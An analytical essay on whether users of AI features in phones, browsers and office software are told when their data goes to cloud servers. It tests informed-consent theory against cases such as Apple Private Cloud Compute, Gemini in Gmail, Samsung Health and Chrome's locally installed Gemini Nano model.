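# Undisclosed cloud processing in AI features and the limits of informed consent

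## Where an AI feature can process data

Phones, browsers, email programs and office software now include AI features that summarise messages, correct paragraphs, translate pages or answer questions about documents. Each feature depends on an AI model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on vast quantities of text to produce more text. The model may run on the user's device or on a remote server belonging to the software's maker or another company. Many products use both, often behind the same button. Someone about to summarise a private email may reasonably want to know whether the text will leave the device, but the interface often does not show it. That omission matters because informed consent requires a person to know and understand the relevant facts before agreeing.

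Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, distinguish between training and inference. During training, developers run large datasets through a model and adjust its parameters, the numerical values that determine its outputs. Inference is the later use of the trained model to produce an output from an input. In on-device processing, inference happens on the user's own hardware, so the input need not leave the device. In cloud processing, the device sends the input over a network to a model on a remote server. Commercial assistants can have billions or even trillions of parameters, so they mostly run on servers. Models that fit on a phone are smaller and weaker.

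### Four paths for one email

Someone might use an AI feature to summarize an email containing a medical test result. In the iOS 27 Mail app, a long press on the message brings up "Ask Siri", which can write the summary, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*. Gmail offers the same service through Gemini, Google's assistant. Where the email is processed depends on the product and sometimes changes from one use to the next.

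On the shortest path, a model on the phone reads the email and writes the summary without sending any data out. This gives no one new access to the text. Anyone holding the unlocked phone could already read it, as could the mail provider that delivered the message. Any copy of the summary stays on the phone unless the app syncs it elsewhere, and the user need see only the result. Apple writes in its September 2026 privacy notice for Apple Intelligence (its name for the AI features in its devices) that its models work this way "in many cases", and gives the ranking of notifications as an example.

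Gemini in Gmail sends the prompt and the relevant email to a model on Google's ordinary servers. Encryption protects them from eavesdroppers in transit, but Knodel and colleagues point out that an assistant needs readable text to produce a useful answer. Google could therefore read the email, and is restrained mostly by its own commitments. In its privacy hub for business, school and public-sector customers, Google promises not to have people review their content, or train generative models on it outside the customer's own domain, without permission. These customers rely on a contract unless they use client-side encryption, under which, Google says, none of its systems or employees has the technical means to read the content.

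How long prompts and responses are kept depends on the account. Administrators of work accounts can keep them for anywhere from 90 days to indefinitely, and the user sees the conversation in a side panel. For personal accounts with a Google AI plan, Google promises in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that Gemini will not store the prompt or the output without permission. In either case, the email was already on Google's servers before anyone asked for a summary, so the request adds a new use of the text but no new recipient. Pasting the same message into another company's app would add a new recipient.

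Confidential inference is cloud processing on hardware-protected servers designed so that the operator cannot read the data. One building block is the trusted execution environment, which Knodel and colleagues compare to a lockbox. It runs one known program, takes inputs and returns outputs, and even the machine's owner should be unable to look inside. Before sending anything, the device checks an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The phone sends the request with the text the model needs, and Apple says the servers keep none of it afterwards and nobody at Apple can see it. The company may still record the approximate size of the request and response, which feature the user chose and how long the job took. The privacy notice describes a log that people can switch on and export as a file, but it mentions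 no message shown when data is sent.

Finally, a vendor's feature can send data to an outside AI company. Apple's devices, for example, can pass requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the device sends the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but passes on a general location derived from it. Users get a clear warning at first, because the extension is off by default and Siri asks before sending anything unless they have named ChatGPT in the request. They can turn that question off in settings.

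What OpenAI may keep depends on whether the user has signed in. Without an account, OpenAI must not train models on the request, or store it unless the law requires it. With an account, OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* explains that conversations can be saved to the account's history and used to improve its models, depending on the user's ChatGPT settings. The same medical email, sent through the same menu, can therefore be discarded after the answer or used for training, depending on a login the user may have completed months earlier.

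An AI feature at work may send an employee's request to an outside company without asking the employee first. Microsoft uses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a subprocessor, a company to which a service provider passes customer data for processing. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers of its Copilot assistant, under Microsoft's own data protection terms. Each organisation's administrator, rather than the employee, decides whether to keep it on. Copilot shows an indicator when a Claude model is in use.

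### How software picks the path

Hybrid routing is a design in which software decides, request by request, whether to use the device or a server. Google offers Android developers a ready-made form of it. In Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*, the developer chooses among four modes:

- ONLY_ON_DEVICE: the app tries the local model and reports an error if that model is unavailable or cannot handle the request.
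- PREFER_ON_DEVICE: the app tries the local model and, if that fails, automatically turns to the cloud.
- PREFER_IN_CLOUD: the app uses the cloud model whenever the device is online and falls back to the local one only when it is offline.
- ONLY_IN_CLOUD: the app uses the cloud model or reports an error.

ONLY_ON_DEVICE is the only setting that guarantees inference stays local. PREFER_ON_DEVICE may send every request to a server if the phone has no suitable model, although its name sounds similar. Each response is labeled ON_DEVICE or IN_CLOUD, so the developer can tell where the request was processed and could show this to the user. But the label arrives with the response, so the user would learn of cloud processing only after their text had been sent.

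Developers can also write their own routing rules. Google's *Hybrid inference* suggests basing them on network delay, battery level, processor load and the complexity of the query. Under such rules, a phone could process an email locally in the morning but send the same email to a server in the evening when the battery is low.

Model ability and memory are among the factors that change more slowly. When Apple introduced its third generation of models in June 2026, it described two that run on devices, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and three that run on PCC servers. The larger on-device model runs only on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models, and iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory (Apple, 2026). *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026) quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, as saying that the routing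 aims to match each request to the model with "the best response at the lowest latency". That aim covers quality and speed but not keeping data on the device, perhaps because Apple already regards PCC as private enough.

Where data is processed can also depend on the task, in ways a user would struggle to guess. Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025) describes a small test of this. The blogger ran the Proofread tool on a 4,000-word article, exported Apple's log and found it empty. Running Summarize on the same text produced a long entry for a request to PCC. The difference was visible only in the exported log. The test used one Mac and a version of the software that Apple has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of where summaries are processed today.

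A software update can change where a feature processes data. An early version of Proofread, a tool in Google's phone keyboard Gboard, sent text to Google's servers. Android Central's *Gboard's new generative AI feature hopes to eliminate embarrassing grammar errors* describes a pop-up that told users this. A message shown when a feature is about to send data is called a point-of-use notice. Later versions of Proofread processed the text on the phone. In 2026, Google's Pixel 11 added a tab of personalised suggestions to the same menu. These draw on typing history and a snapshot of the screen. 9to5Google's *Pixel 11 Gboard Writing tools offer 'Personalized suggestions' with Gemini Intelligence* reports that they use Private AI Compute, Google's confidential inference system, as well as processing on the phone.

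Google does not offer those suggestions in the European Economic Area, and region also affects where other companies' features process data. Apple notes in its Mac help pages that PCC is unavailable in some regions. Microsoft initially left Claude off by default in the European Union, the UK and the EFTA countries, because Claude's processing happens outside the boundary within which Microsoft promises to keep European customers' data. Microsoft later introduced a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. This setting is on by default only for European organisations whose Microsoft accounts date from after 25 March 2026, and the processing still happens outside the boundary.

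Apple gives independent developers a single programming framework through which an app can use the on-device model, PCC, or outside cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, and can switch models during a session. A "summarise" button in such an app could use almost any of the processing routes described above.

### Inference, storage, training and telemetry

"Runs on your device" describes where inference happens. Whether anyone stores the data, whether anyone trains models on it and whether the software sends telemetry are separate facts that can vary independently. Telemetry is data about how people use software or how well it performs, sent to the maker separately from the user's request.

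The scam detector in Google's Chrome browser runs a model on the user's computer but still sends data derived from page content to Google. As Google describes it, when a page shows certain signs typical of fake technical-support pages, such as trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome passes its contents to Gemini Nano, a small local model. The model extracts signals, including the page's apparent purpose. Chrome then sends those signals to Safe Browsing, Google's online service for spotting dangerous sites, for a final verdict. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* explains that under standard protection, Chrome may also send full web addresses and bits of page content in response to suspicious behaviour.

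There is a good case for this design because it protects people from fraud and the page is seldom private. But suppose a mail app used a local model to label the medical email "health, urgent" and sent only the label to its maker. The maker could still truthfully advertise on-device AI. Knodel and colleagues note that confidentiality has a stricter meaning in encrypted messaging, where outsiders must learn nothing about a message, not even its first letter. Sending the label would breach confidentiality in this sense because it reveals the email's topic and urgency.

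Storing data and training on it are also separate practices. Google may hold a business customer's Gemini prompts for years while promising not to train on them. Data kept on the phone can still contribute to training. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* describes a setting called "Improve for everyone", which saves recordings and transcripts of dictation on the device to improve recognition for all users.

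An AI feature can send telemetry whichever path it uses. The size and timing records that Apple may collect for PCC requests contain none of the user's text. If a user has agreed to share Device Analytics, Apple can also gather aggregate trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes, using techniques meant to prevent it from learning any individual's data. Apple does not limit this to cloud requests, so a summary written entirely on the phone could in principle contribute to those statistics.

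### Silence, small print and misleading words

A company can fail to inform users about where a feature sends data by not disclosing it, disclosing it only in a policy or help page, or describing it in a way that leaves a false impression. These failures call for different remedies, and a company that avoids one may still commit another.

Disclosure is often partial. Apple states openly that its features may use Private Cloud Compute (PCC), but for a long time users could not find out which ones did. In *IQ Check* (boberito, 2025), a Mac administrator complained that a year after launch Apple had published no clear list of local and cloud features. The administrator pieced one together from a diagnostic file buried in the operating system, which has entries for tasks such as summarising email threads, and concluded that almost every feature mixed local and cloud processing. Smart Replies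 could use PCC, although the administrator's earlier tests had never triggered it. An ordinary user pressing "summarise" had little chance of working this out, since even a professional with diagnostic tools got it wrong at first.

Small print may explain where an AI feature processes data, but few people will read it before they press the button. Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart* says that translation runs on the phone and summaries are made in the cloud, so anyone who looks it up can learn where an email would be summarized. According to Google's help page for personal accounts, Gemini inside Gmail does not train on a user's email, but if the user shares the same email with the separate Gemini app, other terms apply and Google may use it to train models. Familiar programs pose a particular risk because people have no reason to reread their terms. *Privacy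 Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gives the example of Adobe Acrobat, which began as a simple PDF reader and now has AI features through which users may inadvertently send private documents to cloud services.

Misleading wording is harder to identify because each word may be accurate. Samsung's phones have a switch labelled "Process data only on device". It governs Samsung's own AI features, but SlashGear's *Samsung Users* warns that the Gemini and ChatGPT apps on the same phone still use the cloud. Knodel and colleagues raise a similar concern about messaging. They recommend that providers not make unqualified claims of end-to-end encryption (under which only the sender and recipient can read a message) if a third party uses the content for AI by default.

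Gboard is a more doubtful case. Google's *Use writing tools with Gboard* assures users that "all proofreading and rewriting of text happens on the device", but Google tells developers that Gboard uses custom hybrid inference for its proofreading and rewriting tools. Neither statement has a date, and both may have been true when Google made them. They could describe different versions of Gboard, or the assurance could apply to the phones the help page lists as supported while other phones use the cloud. A user who has only the assurance cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

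## What informed consent requires of a privacy notice

Someone who cannot tell where Gboard proofreads a sentence may still have agreed to the proofreading by tapping "Continue" on a setup screen long ago. Whether that tap counts as informed consent depends on what informed consent requires. The idea developed in medicine, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced an older culture of trusting the doctor to know best.

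### The elements, tried on one button

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements on which writers about medical consent broadly agree: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. They do not define informed consent by this list, because a person can be well informed without any disclosure, as a physician about to undergo a procedure may be. In their account, people give informed consent when they substantially understand a proposal, are substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally authorise someone to go ahead.

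Authorising something requires giving permission, not just complying. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal complies but gives no permission. They also distinguish autonomous authorisation from "effective" consent, which merely satisfies an institution's rules. A nineteen-year-old who has thought for years about giving her twin a kidney can authorise the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective if the legal age for it is twenty-one. Conversely, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. Most taps on "Accept" are similar, in that they can count as valid consent even if the user did not understand the privacy notice.

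Faden and Beauchamp use the term "informed consent" only for medicine and research, though they grant that the concept could cover any substantially autonomous authorisation. Applying the term to software therefore stretches their usage. The stakes in software are also usually lower, and Faden and Beauchamp ask whether minimal-risk procedures need a consent requirement at all. Cloud processing of a newsletter perhaps doesn't need one, so a medical test result is a better example to consider.

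In a hypothetical mail app with hybrid routing, a user taps "Continue" in January on a screen that introduces the AI features and links to a policy stating that they "may use cloud services". In March she presses "Summarise" on a letter from a clinic.

The company's disclosure is true but does not state whether this letter will leave the phone. She could fill the gap with her own knowledge, as the physician does, but few people know enough to do so. Even the Mac administrator, who had diagnostic files, misjudged one of Apple's features. Voluntariness is easier to satisfy, since she can ignore the button and read the letter herself. Competence, which determines who may consent, raises no special difficulty for an adult with a phone.

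Faden and Beauchamp hold that to authorise something, a person must understand that she is taking on responsibility and giving another party permission to act. If she thinks of "Summarise" as a function of her phone, like zooming in, she has no other party in mind, so asking for a summary does not authorise anyone to receive the letter. A feature like this one meets the requirement of voluntariness and arguably that of disclosure, but not those of understanding and authorisation.

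### Telling people more

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) doubts that better privacy notices can repair informed consent. "Privacy self-management" is Solove's term for the legal approach that gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of their data. Under this approach, people's consent legitimises nearly any use of their data, although that consent is often not meaningful. The dilemma is that paternalistic rules, the apparent cure, take away even more of people's freedom to choose.

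Reading the notices would itself be a heavy burden. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year:

- The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes about 10 minutes.
- People encountered an estimated 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by 12, and then by 0.66 for work and 0.74 for home to allow for repeat visits, gives 467 + 995 = 1,462 sites a year.
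- 1,462 sites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year. That is 40 minutes a day.

McDonald and Cranor's low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours. Their paper's conclusion gives "approximately 201 hours", which Solove and other later writers have repeated, but this figure does not follow from the central inputs. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017), an article from the researchers' own university, uses 244 hours. The least certain input is the number of sites. To allow for repeat visits, McDonald and Cranor extrapolated from weekly and monthly counts to a full year, which they acknowledge may not be accurate.

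The estimate also applies poorly to AI features, which most people get from a handful of companies. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2018 count in which the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed, each would take 16 minutes and the whole set a little over five hours. A determined person could read them all in a weekend and still not know where the clinic's letter went, because a policy that covers both possibilities doesn't show which one happened.

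Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, explains why rewriting the policy may not help. Hardly anyone will read or understand a policy that details every flow, condition and exception, but a summary drops the details that would have affected the choice. Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox. For the mail app, the short version is "may use cloud services". The long version would list battery thresholds, word limits, phone models, regions and software versions, and it would be out of date after the next release.

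Medicine seems to have escaped the paradox, since patients sign forms for operations they only dimly understand. Nissenbaum argues that patients rely much less on the form than on doctors' training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes, whereas online users have only the agreement to rely on. If she is right, copying medicine's consent forms into software without its institutions would leave out the more important part.

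Nissenbaum would start instead from contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on information flowing according to the norms of its setting. A norm specifies who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and the conditions for sharing it. Patients accept that a doctor will consult a specialist, but they would be dismayed if the doctor sold their records to a marketing company.

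Nissenbaum's theory distinguishes three ways of summarizing the clinic's letter, which "on-device or cloud" reduces to two. If the device writes the summary, no one new receives the letter. A server that writes the summary and then deletes the text is a new recipient, but it resembles an interpreter in the consulting room, who works for the patient and is bound by the same confidentiality. A server that keeps the letter to improve a product breaks the norm, whatever the policy states. However, no settled norm yet covers AI models reading mail. For new cases, Nissenbaum reasons from the purposes and values of the setting, and two sensible people could do the same and disagree about whether the server is like an interpreter.

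Solove's later proposal keeps consent but gives it less weight. The usual American approach treats people as consenting if they do not opt out, but failing to opt out is no evidence of agreement. An explicit "yes" is better evidence, but still weak. Solove cites research in which requiring people to click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1%. More prompts also tire people, and a recorded click may embolden a company to do more with the data. Solove would therefore treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving companies only a limited licence that is subject to four duties and that the law can invalidate.

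One duty is to obtain consent in a way that matches the risk. The mail app might pause before sending a medical letter to the server but not a newsletter, though it would first have to tell them apart on the phone. Another duty is to respect reasonable expectations, so a company could not justify an unexpected use, such as training AI, by adding a sentence to its policy. A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from choosing to process data on the server because it wanted the data. Under the last duty, consent to unreasonable risks of harm would be void.

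Solove ties the reasonableness of expectations to common social norms and practices, which software companies help to set. If every mail app sends letters to servers for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the reasonable-expectations duty will protect them less.

### Agreeing to a rule that can change

With hybrid routing, a user agrees once, but the software decides where to process each request. Suppose that version 5 of the imagined mail app summarises an email on the phone if the email has under 2,000 words and the battery is above 20 per cent, and otherwise uses the server. On 3 March the owner asks for a summary of a 600-word letter from the clinic, with a PDF attached. The battery is at 70 per cent, so the app summarises the letter on the phone.

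On 28 March the company releases version 6, which sends any email with an attachment to the server because the company's engineers have found that the server handles attachments better. On 7 April the clinic sends another 600-word letter, this time with a PDF. The battery is again at 70 per cent and she presses the same button, but the letter now goes to the server, even though the sentence she accepted in January was true on both days.

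The battery threshold and the update raise different problems. Under version 5, the outcome varied with the battery level, but the rule stayed the same, and a patient person could have learned it. The update replaced the rule. If her January tap also covers April, she agreed to let the company write whatever rule it liked. Solove calls such terms a "blank check" and cites a study of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. Nissenbaum adds that companies often announce this right in the policy itself, so an interested user must keep rereading it.

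Faden and Beauchamp accept that a person can authorise someone else to act within general guidelines, or only to carry out one specific procedure. They also accept that a patient could autonomously leave every treatment decision to a doctor. Similarly, a user who is content to let the app decide when to use a server has arguably given real consent to a general rule, and asking her again before each summary would add nothing.

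A user can let the provider choose where her email is processed, but she has to know that she is handing over that choice and roughly how far it extends. Instead of listing routing conditions, a notice could simply say, "We may send any email you summarise to our servers." Someone who accepts that for every email has accepted the worst case, so any local processing is a bonus. "May use cloud services" is a poor substitute because a reader can take it to mean "rarely". People who accept only local processing would need a switch that guarantees it, or they would have to give up the feature.

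Even a frank general notice may not bring to mind everything it covers, as Solove illustrates with Netflix. American law once required people's consent each time a company disclosed a video they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed one blanket consent to last two years. Someone giving blanket consent may forget a film they would rather hide, which they would have considered if asked about it alone. Similarly, the mail app's user probably had newsletters in mind when consenting in January, two months before the clinic's message arrived.

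Broad consent also needs limits, or it would permit any use of the text. Workable limits would specify which companies may receive the text, for what purpose and for how long. Version 6 would fall within them if the January notice had plainly covered sending any email to the company's own servers. Passing the letter to another AI company, or keeping it for training, would fall outside them and need a new request. An update that moves work from a server to the phone, as Google did with Proofread, needs no request because it takes nothing new from the user. Knodel and colleagues list managing consent over time among the obstacles to obtaining meaningful consent, and they recommend that AI assistants in encrypted services stay off until the user opts in.

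### Samsung Health and the freedom to refuse

The mail app seemed to meet the voluntariness requirement easily because users lost so little by refusing. In July 2026, users of Samsung's health app appeared to have much more to lose. They began to see a request to let Samsung train AI models on their health data, which, according to BGR's *Here's What Happens If You Don't Consent*, included health records and menstrual cycle tracking. Malwarebytes' *Samsung backs down on threat to delete health data* (2026) quotes the warning that appeared when users turned the permission off: "You will not be able to sync health data with your Samsung account". Samsung would also delete their health data unless the law required it to keep them.

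Android Authority (2026) reported on 13 July that Samsung seemed to be holding people's data hostage. Samsung then explained that opting out deletes only the copy it holds for AI training, which it stores separately (Android Authority, *Samsung Health won't actually delete your data if you opt out*, 2026). SamMobile (2026) withdrew consent in a test and found that syncing continued as before.

Malwarebytes treats the episode as a threat that Samsung dropped after a backlash, while SamMobile blames a badly worded message. SamMobile's reading has better support because syncing did continue, though a test made after the backlash cannot show how the app behaved before it. However, on an undated support page about syncing failures, Samsung tells users they are probably missing "required permissions" and asks them to switch on a list of settings that includes the AI-training consent.

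If syncing had really required consent to AI training, the requirement would have been a clear case of what Solove describes as cajoling, in which people consent because they would otherwise have to forgo something. Syncing does not depend on training AI models, and users stood to lose a service and records they already had, which is a greater loss than missing out on a new convenience.

The consent is suspect even if turning the permission off would not have had the consequence the warning described. Anyone who left it on because of the warning chose under a false threat. Faden and Beauchamp's test concerns whether other people controlled the decision, and a company can do that through careless wording as effectively as through deliberate wording. Rewriting the message helps later readers, but Samsung would have to ask again for consent from those who agreed under the old wording.

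### People who never agreed

Someone at the clinic wrote the letter, and it might mention a relative's illness. Neither the writer nor the relative saw the mail app's January screen. Faden and Beauchamp describe authorisation as using a right or power one holds to let another person act, which implies that nobody can pass on a right they lack. The recipient may read the letter and surely may get help reading it, but it is much less clear that she may permit a company to keep the relative's diagnosis and train a model on it.

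Asking every sender for consent is unworkable, and for ordinary email it would often be pointless, since the recipient's mail provider already holds the message. Encrypted messaging is different because the sender has chosen a service on which only the recipient should be able to read the message. Knodel and colleagues count group consent among the issues that providers of encrypted messaging must consider. Suppose each member of a twelve-person chat independently has a one-in-five chance of having switched on a cloud summariser. Refusing the feature on her own phone would protect a sender very little, because the chance that at least one of her eleven readers has switched it on is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent.

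Devices that listen or film extend the problem to people who have not sent any data themselves. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, Klosowski (2026) points to smart glasses from Meta and Google that can record or describe whatever the wearer looks at, and to an Apple Watch feature that records or summarises the wearer's day. Even if the wearer understands and consents to every setting, a colleague across the table has no way to consent or refuse through the device.

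Limits on use protect the sender of a message better than any notice, because they don't require her to know that the summariser exists. Knodel and colleagues recommend that when encrypted content leaves the device for AI processing, no third party should be able to see it and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's request.

### Trusting a company, or limiting it

Many people would rather not make these decisions. Solove quotes Ben-Shahar and Schneider's remark that people are "loosely and broadly, decision averse" and suggests that they may be right to avoid choices they are poorly equipped to make. After more than twenty-five years of work on privacy, Solove admits that he does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. Choosing a phone maker with a good reputation and letting its engineers decide where data is processed can be a sensible way to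 save attention.

Delegation of this kind can even meet Faden and Beauchamp's standard for informed consent, provided that people know they are delegating, but it may still be unwise. The patient's trust rests on the institutions that Nissenbaum describes, and a doctor who betrays it can lose their licence. A phone maker's customers have to rely mostly on its word and its past conduct. Their trust would be better founded if outsiders could check what the company's servers do with the text, or if the law imposed something like Solove's duty of loyalty.

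Both Solove and Nissenbaum conclude that privacy protection should rely more on rules about what companies may do with data. A rule that text sent for a summary may be used only to produce that summary would protect the user who never reads policies, the user whose app changes in April, and the clinic. It would also override some people's wishes. Solove notes that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, and warns that a law overriding every flawed consent would end up micromanaging nearly every use of data. That objection is much weaker when the text belongs partly to someone else than when a person gives up only her own information.

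Privacy notices would still be useful under such rules. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues for keeping them even when they no longer serve to collect consent, because they are among the few established tools of transparency. If a company states in a notice that a feature runs entirely on the phone, a researcher can compare that statement with the traffic leaving the phone, even though it does little for users who never see it.

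## What companies tell users: policies, settings and prompts

Susser's case for keeping privacy notices assumes that somebody reads them. Few users do, but researchers and campaigners have closely read the documents behind AI features, mostly to find out what happens to encrypted messages. A notice is good evidence of what a company has told its customers, but the software may behave differently.

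### Questions the documents left open

Knodel and colleagues first published their study of encryption and AI in December 2024. By the time they revised it in March 2025, two of the three products they covered had new versions. They worked from public documentation, without testing the products, and ended their account of each product with a list headed "What We Still Don't Know". For Galaxy AI, the AI features on Samsung's phones, they could not establish:

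- whether all the cloud processing took place on Google Cloud, or only that of features based on Gemini
- what security measures protected it, and whether these included encryption or trusted hardware
- what notices users received
- whether users knew when AI was at work
- whether users knew if the phone or a server was handling their request.

In early 2025 Samsung's documentation already sorted features into on-device and cloud ones, as its current online guide does. This only partly answers the last question, because Knodel and colleagues wanted to know whether the phone itself shows users this distinction.

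They also found that Samsung gave two accounts of whether people's cloud queries were used for training. According to its documentation as of January 2025, cloud models could train on them. At a launch event the same month, Samsung said that it used the Galaxy S25 phones' cloud queries only to produce a response, deleted the data afterwards and would not train on it. Both accounts could be true if the documentation described older phones, but a customer who had read only the documentation would then have been misinformed about the new ones.

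On Apple Intelligence, the researchers asked how the software chose between the device, Apple's servers and ChatGPT, and whether users would know which it had chosen. Apple has since described the aim of the routing but not the rule it follows, and a determined user can find out from an exportable log where a request went. Such research also goes out of date quickly. The paper recorded as known that Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, created all its images on the device. Apple's September 2026 notice uses Image Playground as its example of a feature that sends the user's description to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so someone who had studied the documentation carefully in 2025 would now be mistaken.

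Meta AI in WhatsApp always used the cloud. WhatsApp explained the assistant's access to messages only the first time a user invoked it. Meta could train on the queries, and Knodel and colleagues found no way to opt out.

### EFF's review of Gemini and Siri

EFF examined the two assistants in *When AI and Secure Chat Meet, Users Deserve Strong Controls Over How They Interact*. The review was online by December 2025, so it describes phones before iOS 27. It covers writing and receiving messages separately because the data takes different routes.

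Android users could link WhatsApp to Gemini and ask it to send a message for them. By default, Google kept these requests indefinitely in a history called Gemini Apps Activity, let human reviewers see them and used them to train its products. If the user switched the history off, Google still kept each request for 72 hours. Google stated in its documentation that it did not review those requests or use them to improve its models. EFF regarded this as a policy choice that no technical barrier enforced.

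When an iPhone user dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the message went to Apple as well as to WhatsApp, along with details such as the recipient's phone number. Apple disclosed this in its privacy policy, and AppleStorm, a network study, confirmed it. But people who choose an encrypted messenger have little reason to look up Apple's policy on dictation.

On Android, users could let Gemini read and summarise their notifications, including those for incoming WhatsApp and Signal messages, through a component called Utilities. EFF found nothing in Google's documentation about what Google collected or stored from these notifications. When EFF asked, Google replied that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data". EFF concluded that nothing technical prevented Google from reading the notifications. Google's reply was too vague to establish this, but it also didn't tell users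 what happened to their data.

In June 2025 Google emailed Android users that Gemini would soon help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". Android Authority (2025) pointed out that recipients could not tell whether this overrode a choice they had made. The email said they could turn off the features but did not explain how.

Apple was clearer about incoming messages. An older version of its privacy notice said that on-device models wrote its summaries of emails, messages and notifications, a statement that reassured EFF. The notice gave this as an example of a task done without data leaving the device. The September 2026 notice for US readers uses the ranking of notifications as its example instead, and replaces "when possible" with "in many cases". Apple may have changed the example for other reasons and may still produce the summaries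 on the phone, but the current notice no longer says that it does.

iOS 27 overtook much of the rest. At the time of the review, Siri could run on the device or on Apple's servers but had nothing like PCC. The new Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June, can use PCC. It can also reach much more of what is on the phone. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, explains that once a user enables it, Siri merges with Spotlight, the phone's search tool. A person who pulls down the screen to find a contact is now also invoking Siri. On one point users were no better off: a request may run on the phone or go to PCC, and anoni.net's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) notes that nothing on the screen shows which.

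None of this applies to iPhones and iPads in the European Union, because Apple withheld Siri AI from them. It blamed regulators for refusing to "engage constructively" with its proposals (Apple, 2026).

### Chrome's 4 GB model

The dispute over Google's Chrome browser began with a file containing Gemini Nano, the small local model behind Chrome's scam detector and its "Help me write" tool. On 4 May 2026, Hanff (2026) reported in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome was putting this roughly 4-gigabyte file on people's computers without asking them.

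Earlier complaints had come from Windows users who noticed their disks filling up. Hanff, who blogs as That Privacy Guy, had clearer evidence from a Chrome profile in which no person had ever typed or clicked anything. A script had created the profile on a Mac on 23 April to audit 100 websites. According to the Mac's log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit, Chrome created a folder for the model on the afternoon of 24 April, unpacked the file and moved it into place, all within 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's records for the profile listed the same version of the model.

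This is better evidence than a policy because it records what the software did. It comes from a single machine, but Google's documentation supports the general point. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* notes that, according to this documentation, Chrome may download generative AI models in the background. Google had therefore disclosed the practice where few people would look, and Chrome displayed no prompt when it downloaded a model.

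Users who deleted the file found that Chrome downloaded it again. Hanff wrote that a deletion would last only if the user disabled Chrome's AI features through its experimental settings or company policy tools, or removed Chrome. That looks too strong, because Chrome's ordinary settings include an "On-device AI" switch, and Parisa Tabriz, who leads Chrome at Google, answered publicly that users could opt out. Hanff found that Google had tied this part of the settings page to the same internal flag as the download, so the switch appeared only as the download became possible. Users would also have to know about the download to use the switch to refuse it.

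Hanff argues that the download broke European privacy law, but its relevance to informed consent for cloud processing is less clear. Installing a model uses the user's disk space and bandwidth but does not send their writing anywhere, and features that run on the device need a locally installed model. The confusion is about which features use it.

Chrome's most prominent AI feature, AI Mode, sends whatever the user types into it to models on Google's servers instead of using the local model. In Chrome 147, the "AI Mode" button is in the address bar, while the features that do use the local model, such as rewriting text in a form or suggesting groups of tabs, are mostly in right-click menus. Turning off AI Mode does not remove the local model's 4 GB file, and AI Mode still works if the user removes that file.

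Hanff argues that a reasonable user who sees the button and knows that Chrome contains a local model will assume that the button uses it. The file-system audit did not test this, since its script never touched the address bar and no users took part. But anyone used to searching from the address bar is also used to sending Google what they type there. The mistake seems most likely among people who have read enough about on-device AI to know that Gemini Nano exists, so that knowledge could mislead them about where their text is processed.

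### The missing words

Later that week, after a tip from a Reddit user, That Privacy Guy published two pictures of the "On-device AI" switch. In the older version, Google told users that Chrome could power features like scam detection with models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Google had removed that quoted phrase in the newer version and moved the switch from the general "System" settings to its own section.

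Hanff saw three possible explanations: the assurance had been false, the design was changing, or Google's lawyers did not want to defend the wording. Google replied that the processing had not changed. If that is right, it rules out a change of design but does not explain why the words were removed.

The scam detector given as an example in the sentence runs its model locally, but Chrome still sends what the model extracts to Google for a verdict. The old sentence was defensible as a description of the model, but most people would have read it as a promise about scam detection, and on that reading it was wrong. Google could therefore be telling the truth about the processing and still have had good reason to drop the words.

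The new sentence is more accurate but less informative. Google removed a doubtful assurance without explaining, next to the switch, what Chrome does send. A user who had kept the feature on because of the old wording would have seen no sign that the wording had changed.

### Websites that use the local model

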